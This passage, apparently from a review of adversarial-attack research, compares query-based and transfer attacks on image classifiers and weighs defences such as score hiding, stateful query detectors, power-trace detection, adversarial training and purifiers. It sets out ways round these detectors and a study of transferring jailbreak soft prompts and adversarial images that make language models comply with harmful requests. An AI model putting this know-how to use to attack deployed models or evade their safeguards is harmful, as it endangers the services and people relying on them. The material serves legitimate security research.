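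Krone and colleagues compared the new attack with Square Attack, a random search that adds coloured squares to the image. On a CIFAR-10 network, both succeeded on every image, but the new attack needed an average of 107 queries, compared with 147 for Square Attack. The form of the score made an even larger difference. In a smaller test, the new attack averaged 579 queries with raw probabilities and 107 with their logarithms, which magnify small changes in low probabilities.

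The results on ImageNet were mixed. Against a vision transformer, the new attack had a lower median query count than Square Attack (79 to 102) but a higher average (311 to 204), because some images needed far more queries. Against Inception-v3, Square Attack had the lower median and average, although the new attack needed fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images.

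## When does a proxy stop tracking the target?

A proxy that correlates closely with the target at first can stop tracking it if the attacker optimises the proxy too far. Each optimisation step favours any change that raises the proxy, including changes that do not affect the target. Parallel hardware or a long radio path can also make a proxy unreliable before the attack begins.

### Selection and over-optimisation

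Suppose an attacker prepares 1,000 candidate changes to an image, scores each one on a surrogate and submits the highest scorer. Suppose also that the proxy score and the target's loss are jointly normal (two bell curves with a straight-line relationship) with a correlation of 0.3. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{target} \mid \text{proxy}=p] = 0.3\,p$$

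The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages about 3.2, so the winner scores about 3.2 on the proxy but only 1.0 on the target. Most of its lead on the proxy comes from errors in its favour. It is still a good choice, with about an 84% chance of being above average on the target. With a million candidates, the winner would score 4.9 on the proxy and 1.5 on the target.

In this example, more selection brings smaller and smaller gains but never does harm, because the distributions are bell curves. If the proxy's errors take extreme values more often than the target's loss does, the very highest proxy scores come almost entirely from error, and the selected candidate's expected loss on the target falls towards the average.

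Following a gradient is riskier than choosing from a fixed set, because it can build changes that random candidates would never contain. Suppose that after t steps the proxy has risen by t and the target's loss by

$$t - 0.1t^2$$

The first step adds 0.9 to the gain. The gain peaks at 2.5 after five steps, where its slope, 1 − 0.2t, reaches zero. Every later step reduces it, and by t = 10 none is left, although the proxy has risen steadily to 10. The formula is the earlier curvature bound with a starting slope of 1 and M = 0.2.

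The correlation between proxy and target is 0.97 over the first half of this path and −0.97 over the second half. An attacker who tested the proxy only at the start would have had good reason to trust it. *PAL* (2024) found that in attacks on language models, a proxy model's loss could move in the opposite direction to the target's.

Researchers who train language models call this over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. The proxy there is a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a second "gold" reward model replaced human judges, so the researchers could measure the true score directly. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the gold score rose with roughly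 the square root of the distance, then declined. The relationship between the two scores was similar for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of many answers. Penalising distance from the starting point did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

### Overfitting to a surrogate

An over-optimised transfer attack overfits to the surrogate, exploiting peculiarities that the target does not share. Kurakin and colleagues saw signs of this in 2016, using four ImageNet networks as surrogates and targets in turn. Among examples that fooled their own surrogate, an average of 54% of those made in one step also fooled another network, compared with 39% of those made in many small steps.

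That comparison exaggerates the harm from extra steps. The one-step attack fooled its surrogate less often, and the images it succeeded on were probably easier. Across all the altered images, the targets' average error rates were 51% and 46%.

A recent benchmark found a larger gap. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images and changes of up to 16 brightness levels. Averaging their results by type of target gives these success rates for untargeted attacks:

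| Attack | Steps | The surrogate itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 1 | 49% | 45% | 16% |
| Repeated sign steps | 10 | 100% | 29% | 12% |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 10 | 100% | 50% | 23% |
| Search for flat peaks (MEF) | 10 | 99% | 94% | 82% |
| Random transformations (OPS) | 10 | 100% | 99% | 95% |

Increasing the number of plain steps from one to ten doubled the success rate on the surrogate but reduced it on every other network. Overfitting to the surrogate may not be the only reason for the drop. The one-step attack moves each pixel by the full 16 levels, while ten steps of 1.6 levels move a pixel that far only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. The ten-step attack therefore probably changed the images less.

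The lower rows show that an attacker can avoid most of the drop in success on other networks. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones, which smooths out directions that matter only briefly. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), success on other networks fell gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten without momentum, but stayed high with it.

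Random transformations help because an attack that has to succeed on many altered copies of an image can't rely on changes that work only on one exact arrangement of pixels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial examples deliberately made to fool one network but transfer poorly to others. Applying the random image alterations from that network's training restored the correct label for about 86% of these examples.

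With these improvements, success tends to level off as the number of steps grows. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that most transfer methods were close to their best after 50 steps. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a targeted attack on six commercial models that accept images succeeded on 69.5% of attempts after 100 steps, 85.5% after 300, 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. Each figure covers 600 attempts, so the one-point difference between 300 and 500 steps could easily be chance. The perturbation budget probably helps prevent a collapse like the one in the t − 0.1t² example, because it limits how far the image can move in a bad direction.

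An attacker without access to the target cannot measure when success on the target peaks, and the surrogate is a poor guide. Suya and colleagues found that transfer attacks fooled their surrogates on nearly 100% of images almost at once, while success on the target was still low. One targeted attack went from under 20% success on the target to nearly 80% when it ran for longer, so stopping once the surrogate was fooled would have been too early. Waiting for the surrogate's loss to level off can make the attack run too long. Against a network hardened by training on adversarial examples, untargeted success peaked after about ten steps, while the surrogate's loss kept rising until the end of the run.

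Attacks can also stall when they follow a surrogate without checking whether its direction works on the target. In 2020, Ma and colleagues tested such an attack, which queried the target after each step only to see whether it had been fooled. On three networks trained on TinyImageNet, the attack succeeded on 16% to 26% of images within 10,000 queries. Half of those successes came within the first 35 to 44 queries, so thousands of further steps achieved little. Adding the switching described earlier raised the success rate to between 97% and 99% with the same surrogate.

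On four CIFAR-10 networks, the untargeted attack made this correction at 56% to 62% of its steps, switching direction only when the surrogate's direction had lowered the target's loss. The surrogate's direction was therefore wrong more often than right over the whole attack. Images that are hard to attack account for most of the steps, which makes the surrogate look worse than it is on a typical image. Reversing a step may also leave the image at a point where the surrogate suggests the direction that just failed.

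### Raw inputs and internal representations

A surrogate can fail even if its output matches the target's for every input. This happens when the attacker changes the surrogate's internal values, or representations, instead of its input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proves that this can happen in a simple network, f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal values and w is the weights that turn them into an output.

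Suppose a second network stores its internal values as Q⁻¹φ(x) instead of φ(x) and uses the weights Qᵀw instead of w. The two transformations cancel, so both networks compute the same function, and any change to x has the same effect on both outputs. But adding the same δ to the internal values changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which may be completely different.

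If Q is a rotation and the attacker picks the most effective δ for the first network, which points along w, then

$$\frac{\text{effect on the second network}}{\text{effect on the first network}} = \cos\angle(w,\,Qw)$$

For a random rotation, this ratio averages zero and is negative half the time. With H internal values, its typical size is about √(2/(πH)), the same as the cosine for a random direction in an image. For H = 4,096, that is about 0.012.

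The study's experiments fit this result. Attacks that changed pixels transferred between the ten CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, but attacks that changed internal values mostly did not. A larger budget made the internal-value attacks stronger on the surrogate but did not improve their transfer.

The researchers then tested attacks that make language models comply with harmful requests. To attack internal values, they used a soft prompt, which is 80 adjustable lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. Soft prompts made for one model mostly had no effect on others with the same internal size. Attacks written in ordinary text could transfer to other models. The researchers optimised each text against two of 16 models that accept images and tried it on the other 14, where success ranged from 0% to 100%.

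The researchers propose that models trained on similar data learn similar responses to inputs but encode them differently. If so, internal attacks should transfer between models with matching encodings. To test this, they used 13 versions of one Llama model fine-tuned on different data. The cosine similarities between the versions' internal values were above 0.9, and soft prompts transferred consistently between them. Independently developed models had cosine similarities below 0.05.

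This supports the explanation but does not isolate the cause, since versions of one model also share nearly all their weights. A second similarity measure, which ignores rotations, reached 0.99 for some unrelated models. That fits the proof, because the internal values of two models can form the same pattern but with different rotations.

The study also offers a possible explanation for why earlier researchers could not transfer images that make a model comply with harmful requests. Each model it examined uses an adapter to convert image features into a form the language model can process, and each adapter does this differently. An image would therefore act like a change to the model's internal values, even though the attacker changes only pixels.

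This makes the two kinds of attack hard to distinguish in advance. Like the failed attacks, the attacks built on CLIP encoders changed pixels, but they did alter how commercial models described a picture. They only had to change what the model appeared to recognize in the picture, whereas the failed attacks had to control its reply through the adapter and the language model. Whether an attack succeeds may depend as much on how far into the model its effect must carry as on where it enters.

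The researchers acknowledge other limits. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, and the soft prompts varied greatly in strength between runs. They did not test models that process text and images together from the start. Their similarity measures are rules of thumb, with no proof that a high score is enough for transfer.

### One example, one attempt

A success rate is an average over many images, but some attackers have only one chance. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the example of someone who wants to pass through an airport without its face-recognition system identifying them. They can practise on a surrogate, but even a 20% risk of getting caught would be unacceptable.

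Katzir and Elovici tested whether an attacker with a surrogate model could know in advance that a particular adversarial example would transfer to the target. The attacker lacked only the target's parameters. The surrogate and 100 targets had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting values. For each image, they made 100 different adversarial changes on the surrogate and counted how many targets each one fooled.

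On handwritten digits, the average example fooled 8% of the targets, and only 2% gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 36% and 23%. These rates are low partly because the method looks for examples just across the surrogate's decision boundary. A target whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify them correctly. Ordinary transfer attacks usually push examples further past the surrogate's boundary.

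Success also varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. For CIFAR-10, the share of targets that an example fooled had a standard deviation of 0.45 across all examples, but only 0.19 among versions of the same photograph. Versions of one photograph tend to succeed or fail together, so making more of them helps less than the average suggests. Ten independent attempts with a 36% chance each would include at least one success 99% of the time, but ten versions of one photograph would do so less often.

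Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting whether a single example will transfer is practically impossible. Their main evidence comes from a second surrogate, trained the same way from different starting values. They made matching examples on both surrogates and checked how often each pair had the same result on a target. The results agreed 82% of the time for targeted transfer and 80% for untargeted. When they excluded examples that never fooled any target, agreement fell to 14% and 27%.

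This test is harsher than it looks because removing the examples that always failed necessarily removes much of the agreement. The two examples in each pair also changed the photograph in different ways. An attacker could instead try one finished example on a collection of their own models.

The CIFAR-10 figures suggest that this way of predicting success might work, though the researchers did not test it. A share that averages 0.36 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.48, so a standard deviation of 0.45 would mean that most examples fooled either nearly all the targets or nearly none. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that perfect transfer was extremely rare.

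An example that fools all of 20 test models could still fail on as many as 14% of similar models, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the attacker would need an example that fools about 300 test models without a failure. The test models must also resemble the target. When Katzir and Elovici tried their digit examples on random forests, the average example fooled 74% of them, but an example's success on neural networks correlated only weakly (0.24) with its success on the forests.

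An average success rate is useful to an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts, such as a spammer who sends thousands of altered images. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) discusses failures that have serious consequences for the attacker and argues for measuring transfer under different levels of knowledge about the target.

### Targeted attacks and mismatched models

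Targeted attacks need closer agreement between the surrogate and the target model because the image must end up in the attacker's chosen class. The tests with related classes showed that pushing it into some other wrong class is not enough.

Wang and colleagues ran five attacks both ways, with ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. All five methods compute the gradient from transformed versions of the image or surrogate. These are their average success rates on the seven ordinary networks other than the surrogate:

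| Transformation | Any wrong answer | The chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformations (OPS) | 96% | 24% |
| Learned combinations of transformations (L2T) | 85% | 78% |
| Shuffled and rotated blocks (BSR) | 84% | 27% |
| Elastic warping (DeCoWA) | 82% | 26% |
| Changed artistic style (STM) | 79% | 15% |

Four of the methods lost more than two thirds of their success when the attacker chose the answer the model had to give, while L2T lost less than a tenth. The loss therefore depends heavily on the method, and the method that works best for untargeted attacks can work poorly for targeted ones.

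Ma and colleagues measured weaker alignment with the target's true gradient in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. Across eight surrogates for one CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 in untargeted attacks and from 0.09 to 0.19 in targeted ones. Each surrogate's average was a fifth to two fifths lower in targeted attacks. The two kinds of attack used different loss functions, which may account for some of the difference.

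Attacks that aim for a specific wrong answer, called targeted attacks, can transfer especially poorly to a different architecture. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a basic attack on several surrogates at once fooled the four vision transformers on an average of 54% of images when any wrong answer counted. The targeted version succeeded against them on less than 1%, although it reached almost 100% on three of the four convolutional networks.

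Some targets are easier to fool whatever the surrogate, so differences in architecture do not explain all such gaps. One attack in the benchmark (FPR), using a vision transformer as its surrogate, fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network, on 84% of images, but PiT, another transformer, on only 55%. The low rates on transformers in the earlier table may therefore partly reflect how hard those models are to fool.

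Differences in training matter too, as the weak attacks from surrogates trained on web pictures showed. Even models with the same architecture can be trained differently. Wang and colleagues point out that newer public versions of ResNet, trained with stronger image alterations, are more robust than the old ones. An attacker who knows only that the target is a ResNet-50 may have developed the attack on a less robust version.

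## Can a defender break the correlation?

A defender can make almost any single proxy less useful, but the attacker can often switch to another. Hiding a model's scores still leaves its labels visible, and a detector that catches long searches will miss an attack that needs only a few queries. Training the target to resist small input changes protects against every proxy to some extent, although models trained this way are easier to attack using one another as proxies.

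### Hiding or blurring the scores

The simplest defence is to return only the top label, which forces the attacker into the hard-label setting. Rounding the scores is a milder defence. If scores are rounded to two decimal places, a change of 0.001 usually doesn't show, so the slope appears to be zero. But an attacker can add random noise to many copies of an image and average their rounded scores. Some scores round up and others round down, so the average recovers some of the hidden detail. Ilyas and colleagues compute their substitute score in the same way from labels, which are the extreme case of rounded scores.

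A defender can also add random noise to the scores, or to the input before the model processes it. *ADS-C* (2026), which presents a defence against copying a model, points out that an attacker can recover the clean signal by sending the same input many times. Noise therefore means the attacker needs more queries, but it doesn't stop the attack. Honest users send each input once and can't average the noise away.

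Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested input noise on ImageNet images that their models had classified correctly. The noise made the models misclassify 1% to 3% of these images at a weaker setting and 3% to 4% at a stronger one.

Other defences distort the scores without randomness and keep the top label. AAA (2022) changes the gap between the two highest scores. One version reverses the slope over short intervals, so a change that brings the model closer to a mistake seems to move it further away. This misleads an attacker who trusts the scores, but not one who reverses direction when the search stalls. A second version uses a wavy curve that misleads the attacker only over some intervals. Fu and colleagues' own defence jumps between rising and falling lines at many points, so neither direction is reliable for long.

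They tested these defences against Square Attack, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value and 2,500 queries, and against three versions of it adapted to defences. These are the results for one network:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Under the ordinary attack | Under the most damaging of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Input noise, stronger setting | 96% | 53% | 53% |
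| AAA, reversed slopes | 100% | 73% | 22% |
| AAA, wavy curve | 100% | 52% | 37% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72% | 61% |

The last column is only as reliable as the attacks they tried, and a better-designed one could lower the 61%.

The gradient-confusion defence of Javeri and colleagues did well in similar tests. On a CIFAR-10 network, it reduced Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99% to 31%, while input noise reduced it to 81% and noise on the raw scores to 64%. The defence did not reduce accuracy, but it distorts the scores that some users rely on. On ImageNet, it moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability from some labels to others, about five times as much as input noise did.

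The misdirection is also weaker than its name suggests. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the gradient implied by the altered scores was on average only 25° to 28° away from the true one, a cosine of about 0.9. Javeri and colleagues' theory implies that a 28° error would mislead an attacker on about 16% of small random steps, which an attacker willing to make more queries could tolerate. Square Attack takes large steps, which may be why the defence hinders it more. In a test on a vision transformer, two adaptive attacks succeeded on 24% and 30% of images, compared with 34% for the ordinary attack. Those two attacks were probably poorly suited to this defence, so the result is weak evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker.

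None of these distortions affects an attacker who ignores the scores, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. On a ResNet-50, the best score defence that Javeri and colleagues tested still let Square Attack fool the model on 47% of images within 1,000 queries. DPAttack, which uses only labels, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on nearly all images with the same budget and number of queries. These defences leave the labels unchanged. The two tests used different images, but the gap is large. A transfer attack doesn't need the target's output. Constant-time code and deliberate wrong decisions have the same limitation, because each interferes with only one signal.

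### Detecting the search

A query-based attack sends many slightly different versions of one image. A stateful detector stores a compact record of past queries and compares new ones with it. Blacklight, a 2022 design, coarsens the pixel values, computes short codes from small stretches of the image and flags a query that shares many codes with an earlier one. It compares queries from all users, so spreading an attack over several accounts doesn't help. That tactic did help against an earlier detector, which checked each account separately.

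Innocent queries can also resemble each other, as when a security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage that examines the target's scores. In an attack, each query depends on the responses to earlier ones, so the score for the original label tends to drift. Once the first stage has collected at least 15 similar queries, the second runs a statistical test for correlation over time in their scores. The first stage also uses secret randomness, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out what counts as similar.

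Lee and colleagues mixed queries from five attacks with ordinary photographs and camera frames. Averaged over the attacks, the results were:

| Detector | Attack queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries flagged, ImageNet | Innocent share of flagged queries, CIFAR-10 | Innocent share of flagged queries, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 91% | 31% | 42% |
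| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-stage design | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |

They call the last two columns false-positive rates, a term that usually means the share of innocent queries that a detector flags. Their columns show the share of alarms that come from innocent queries, which depends on how common attacks are. That share would be higher on a service where attacks are much rarer than in this test.

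A second test, which is easier to interpret, used 100 benign sequences of successive camera frames. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 when set up for CIFAR-10 and 96 when set up for ImageNet. The two-stage design flagged none of them and caught all 100 attack sequences. Different footage could be harder, since the scores might also drift as a car drives towards the camera.

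Any detector of this kind needs a quick way to compare images, and an attacker may find queries that this comparison fails to match but that still help the search. An attacker can also probe the detector to learn how much variation it tolerates. With Blacklight in place, an attack that did this fooled the target on 35% or 55% of 20 ImageNet images, depending on the search method, but took an average of 23,000 to 41,000 queries. Against the first stage of the new design, it never succeeded within 50,000 queries.

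A more basic limitation is that detection can be too slow. The two-stage design took an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The surrogate-based attack of Lord and colleagues needed a median of 18 queries or fewer, so it would often succeed before being detected. A transfer attack that submits a single image produces no sequence of queries to detect. Stateful detection is therefore most useful against attackers with poor proxies, who need more queries.

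### Reading the device's power use

A detector that checks each input separately can catch an adversarial example that arrives only once. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) does this on microcontrollers by measuring power use, which leaks information that attackers have also exploited. The device's owner doesn't need the model's parameters, so the method also works for a licensed model whose maker keeps them secret.

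1. Before using the device, the owner records its power use on about 100 harmless inputs from each class, while the model computes its final layer.
2. The owner picks one recording per class as a template and measures how closely the others match it.
3. When a new input arrives, the system records the power use once and compares it with the template for the label the model predicts.
4. The system flags the input if so unusual a match would have a probability below 1 in 100,000 for a harmless input of that class.

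The method relies on adversarial examples producing unusual activity inside the network. An altered 0 that the model reads as a 6 activates the final layer slightly differently from a real 6. Across 318,400 tests with digits, photographs and spoken commands on two chips, the system missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms.

That is surprisingly accurate, given how poorly Sanjaya and Mishra's classifiers could read a model's confidence from power traces. The tasks differ, since AdvScan only has to detect that a trace is unusual for its class. But drift in the chip's temperature could also make two sets of recordings look different. A replication that alternated harmless and altered inputs would rule this out.

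Paul and Zuzak also simulated an attacker who knows the detector's threshold. This attacker started with a large change and weakened it until the system stopped flagging the input. In 500 trials for each type of attack, the change was by then too weak to fool the model. But the attacker only adjusted the size of the change and never tried to make the power trace look normal. In a stronger test, the attacker would also optimize the change so that the power trace matches the template.

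Running the check on the chip increases the time per input from about 1 to 2.6 milliseconds. Running it on a separate processor brings the total to between 13 and 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection. The owner can avoid the delay by running the check in parallel, but the device may then act on a wrong answer before the alarm. Each new device or model needs its own templates, and ageing hardware needs new ones from time to time. An alarm may also mean a hardware fault, since the system detects unusual power use whatever the cause. Evening out the chip's power use to stop attackers from reading it would probably disable the detector too.

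### Changing the target model

A transfer attack does more damage when the target's loss is steep and when its gradient aligns with the surrogate's. A defender can try to reduce the steepness or the alignment.

Adversarial training, or hardening, makes the loss less steep, which weakens attacks from any proxy. It also reduces alignment with ordinary surrogates. A test in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* separates the two effects. With changes of up to 4 brightness levels, an attack using the exact gradient fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 100% of images and a hardened one on 32%. When the attacker used the ordinary network as a surrogate for the hardened one, the rate was 0.4%. The smaller gradient accounts for the drop from 100% to 32%, and the poor match between the two networks accounts for the further drop to 0.4%.

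Hardening also makes models less accurate on ordinary images. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) collected dozens of models. The defended ones averaged 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet, compared with 94% and 76% for the undefended ones.

Input purification leaves the classifier alone and cleans each image first, for example by blurring or compressing it. If r is the purifier and f the loss of the classifier behind it, the gradient of the combined system is

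$$\nabla_x f(r(x)) = J_r(x)^{\top}\,\nabla f\big(r(x)\big)$$

where the matrix $J_r$ describes how the purifier's output responds to small changes in its input. A purifier that smooths away fine patterns shrinks the parts of the gradient that an ordinary attack relies on. The remaining parts point in a different direction from the classifier's own gradient, so alignment with an ordinary surrogate falls too. An attacker who puts a similar purifier in front of the surrogate can restore much of that alignment.

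A defender can use private data or an unusual design to make a model differ from public ones, but this reduces only its alignment with them. The loss stays as steep as before, so an attacker who estimates the gradient from queries is unaffected. The model can also differ only so much, because it has to recognise the same objects as the public models.

### Purifiers with the same weaknesses

*Shared Vulnerabilities* tested eight purifiers: two blur filters, JPEG compression and five based on diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it. All eight protected an ordinary ResNet-50 well against an attack not designed to get around them. With changes of up to 4 levels, the attack succeeded on an average of 16% of images, compared with 100% without a purifier.

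The researchers then made adversarial examples through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model that removes noise in three steps. They used a standard gradient attack, except that they averaged the gradient over several runs because the purifier is random. The attack succeeded on an average of 79% of images against the eight purifiers, with a range of 58% to 96%. The paper's headline figure of 80.4% also includes the unprotected classifier. A small part of this success comes from the purifiers' own mistakes, which made the classifier wrong on about 7% of unaltered images.

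The surrogate in these tests used exactly the same classifier as the target, which gave the attacker an important advantage. The results show that hiding the choice of purifier gives little protection, but they don't show what happens if the classifier is also secret. Attacks also transferred better in one direction than the other. Against four of the five diffusion purifiers, examples made on a surrogate with a simple blur filter fooled the classifier on only 7% to 13% of images.

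The researchers chose a budget of 4 levels because they consider the usual test for transfer attacks too permissive. That test allows 16 levels and counts any wrong answer as a success. They argue that such large changes may damage the image rather than exploit a weakness the models share. The strongest attack they tested, OPS, fooled three ordinary networks on an average of 72% of images at 16 levels but 14% at 4 levels. When it had to make the networks give a chosen answer at 16 levels, it succeeded on 12%.

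The drop from 72% to 14% does not prove their point, because an attack gains less from a smaller budget even when two models share a weakness. A plain gradient attack from the same surrogate fooled the three networks on only 6% of images at 16 levels, so size alone does not explain why changes that large fool models. The criticism is still useful because the same plain attack reached 79% when the researchers used a hardened surrogate, which shows that a simple attack can also score highly in this test. They recommend testing with smaller budgets and chosen answers, and leaving out images that any of the models already gets wrong.

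### Do hardened models make better surrogates?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about this. In *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), hardened surrogates produced stronger transfer attacks than ordinary ones. Fenaux and colleagues, who first released their study in November 2025, found no relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. The designs differ in several ways:

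| | *Defense That Attacks* | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Four small networks, each in an ordinary and a hardened version | Ordinary networks, and hardened ones of low, medium and high robustness |
| Targets | Eight larger networks, each in both versions | 78 CIFAR-10 and 85 ImageNet models |
| Attacks | One | Nine |
| Largest change to a pixel | 16 levels | 8 levels on CIFAR-10, 4 on ImageNet |
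| Hardening | Trained against changes of 2 levels | Public defences from a benchmark that tests at 8 and 4 levels |

The claim of no relation comes from a separate experiment on hardened models only. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 hardened CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each pick as a surrogate to attack the other hardened models. For the nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. The experiment included no ordinary surrogates, so its results cannot contradict a comparison between hardened and ordinary ones.

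Ten surrogates are also too few to rule out a relation. A measured correlation of 0.5 from ten points is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.9. And an ordinary correlation could miss the relation if moderately robust surrogates worked best.

Their main experiment is more comparable. These are the ImageNet results of both studies, using Fenaux and colleagues' surrogate of medium robustness:

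| Surrogate | Target | Accuracy left, *Defense That Attacks* | Rise in error rate, Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hardened | 48% | 2 points |
| Hardened | Hardened | 13% | 4 points |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 33% | 33 points |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 27% | 8 points |

In both studies, hardened surrogates worked better than ordinary ones against hardened targets. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on a hardened surrogate raised the error rate of hardened targets by an average of 9 points, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary surrogate. The results differed for ordinary targets, where hardened surrogates were slightly better in one study and much worse in the other.

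The size of the changes probably explains much of this. Hardened models rely more on visible shapes, which an attacker can alter more easily with a larger budget. The tests in *Shared Vulnerabilities* fit this explanation. With a budget of 16 levels, attacks from a hardened surrogate were very effective against ordinary networks, but with 4 levels, a plain gradient attack from a hardened ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on only 6% of images.

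The strength of the hardening may matter too. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were trained to resist changes of only 2 levels, so they may have kept many of the fragile features that ordinary models use. Fenaux and colleagues' results with LGV, one of their nine attacks, also suggest that strength matters. LGV continues to train the surrogate before attacking, which they suspect undoes some of its hardening. With LGV, the hardened ImageNet surrogate raised the error rate of ordinary targets by 31 points, not far below the ordinary surrogate's 39. An experiment that varied both the budget and the strength of the hardening on the same networks could settle the question.

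*Defense That Attacks* also concludes that hardened models are especially vulnerable to one another, because accuracy was lowest (13%) when both models were hardened. That overstates the effect, since most of its hardened models were only 56% to 69% accurate on unaltered images and so had less accuracy to lose.

The studies agree that testing a hardened model only with attacks from ordinary surrogates makes it look safer than it is. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the best attack from ordinary surrogates raised the error rate of hardened targets by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack from a hardened surrogate raised it by 17.2.

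### What a defender loses by disclosing its defence

If an attack works best when the surrogate and the target are both hardened or both ordinary, a defender might gain by keeping its choice secret. Fenaux and colleagues analysed this as a game in which each side picks an ordinary or a hardened model. These are the target's error rates on ImageNet for one of the attacks:

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
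|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces its choice should pick the hardened model. The attacker then uses a hardened surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it uses the ordinary model with probability q, both surrogates do equally well when

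$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine attacks on two datasets. Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not change it on CIFAR-10.

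These losses are so small that a different selection of models could change them. They also apply only to an attacker who never queries the target. If other attackers can send queries, a defender could easily lose more than 0.34 points by using an ordinary model a fifth of the time.

The comparison also combines two changes, because a defender who discloses its choice in this game must also stop choosing at random. The loss comes from giving up randomness. In a zero-sum game, the best random strategy guarantees the same result even if the opponent knows the probabilities. A defender could therefore publish that it uses a hardened model 78.5% of the time without doing worse, as long as the attacker can't tell which model will process a particular input.

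## How well do these attacks work in practice?

Published success rates above 90% mostly come from tests that favour the attacker. In a large 2022 study of commercial image-recognition services, transfer attacks caused errors on 6% to 23% of images on average, depending on the service. Newer attacks often change how commercial AI models describe a picture, but they rarely make the description match the attacker's target closely.

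### Assumptions about the attacker

Suya and colleagues sorted attacks by four assumptions: whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final image, how much of the output they see, how closely their data resemble the target's training data, and whether they have enough data to train a good model. This gives 24 combinations, half of which had no published attack as of 2023.

Some of these gaps are realistic. Researchers had designed no attack for someone with plenty of data from a different source than the target's, although anyone can collect such data from the internet. Later tests by Jalwana and colleagues, which used surrogates trained on web data, suggest that attacks are much weaker in this setting.

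Many real services return scores for only the top few labels. Ilyas and colleagues had designed the only attack for this setting before Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to it, allowing 100,000 queries per image. The adapted attack clearly beat the older one but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. An attacker who sees scores could ignore them and use SignFlip, so results from attacks designed for this setting understate the risk.

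Mismatched assumptions can also make a new attack look better than it is. The ODS-RGF paper compared its query attack, which is guided by four surrogates, with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues let Square Attack benefit from the same surrogates by first trying an ordinary transfer attack on each image and running Square Attack only where that failed.

| Attack | Surrogates used | Attack success rate | Average queries |
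|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square Attack | Four | 100% | 117 |

With equal resources, the older method needed less than a tenth as many queries as the newer one.

Accounting for computing time can also change how attacks rank. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, but some attacks take much longer per step. In one of Suya and colleagues' tests, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps but better after the same amount of time, because it ran nearly twice as fast.

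### Budgets and definitions of success

*Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) describes three conditions a study may impose before counting an attack as successful. The target must give a wrong answer, the attacker must stay within a query limit, and the change to the image must stay within a perturbation budget. Only two of the 20 attacks in the survey had success rates that reflected all three.

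On Inception-v3, ZO-ADMM had a reported success rate of 100% (98% in the results table), while Square Attack had 92.2%. But ZO-ADMM was tested with no limit on how much it could change the image, so its higher rate does not show that it is the stronger attack.

The type of budget matters as well. These are the results they collected for Square Attack when any wrong answer counted:

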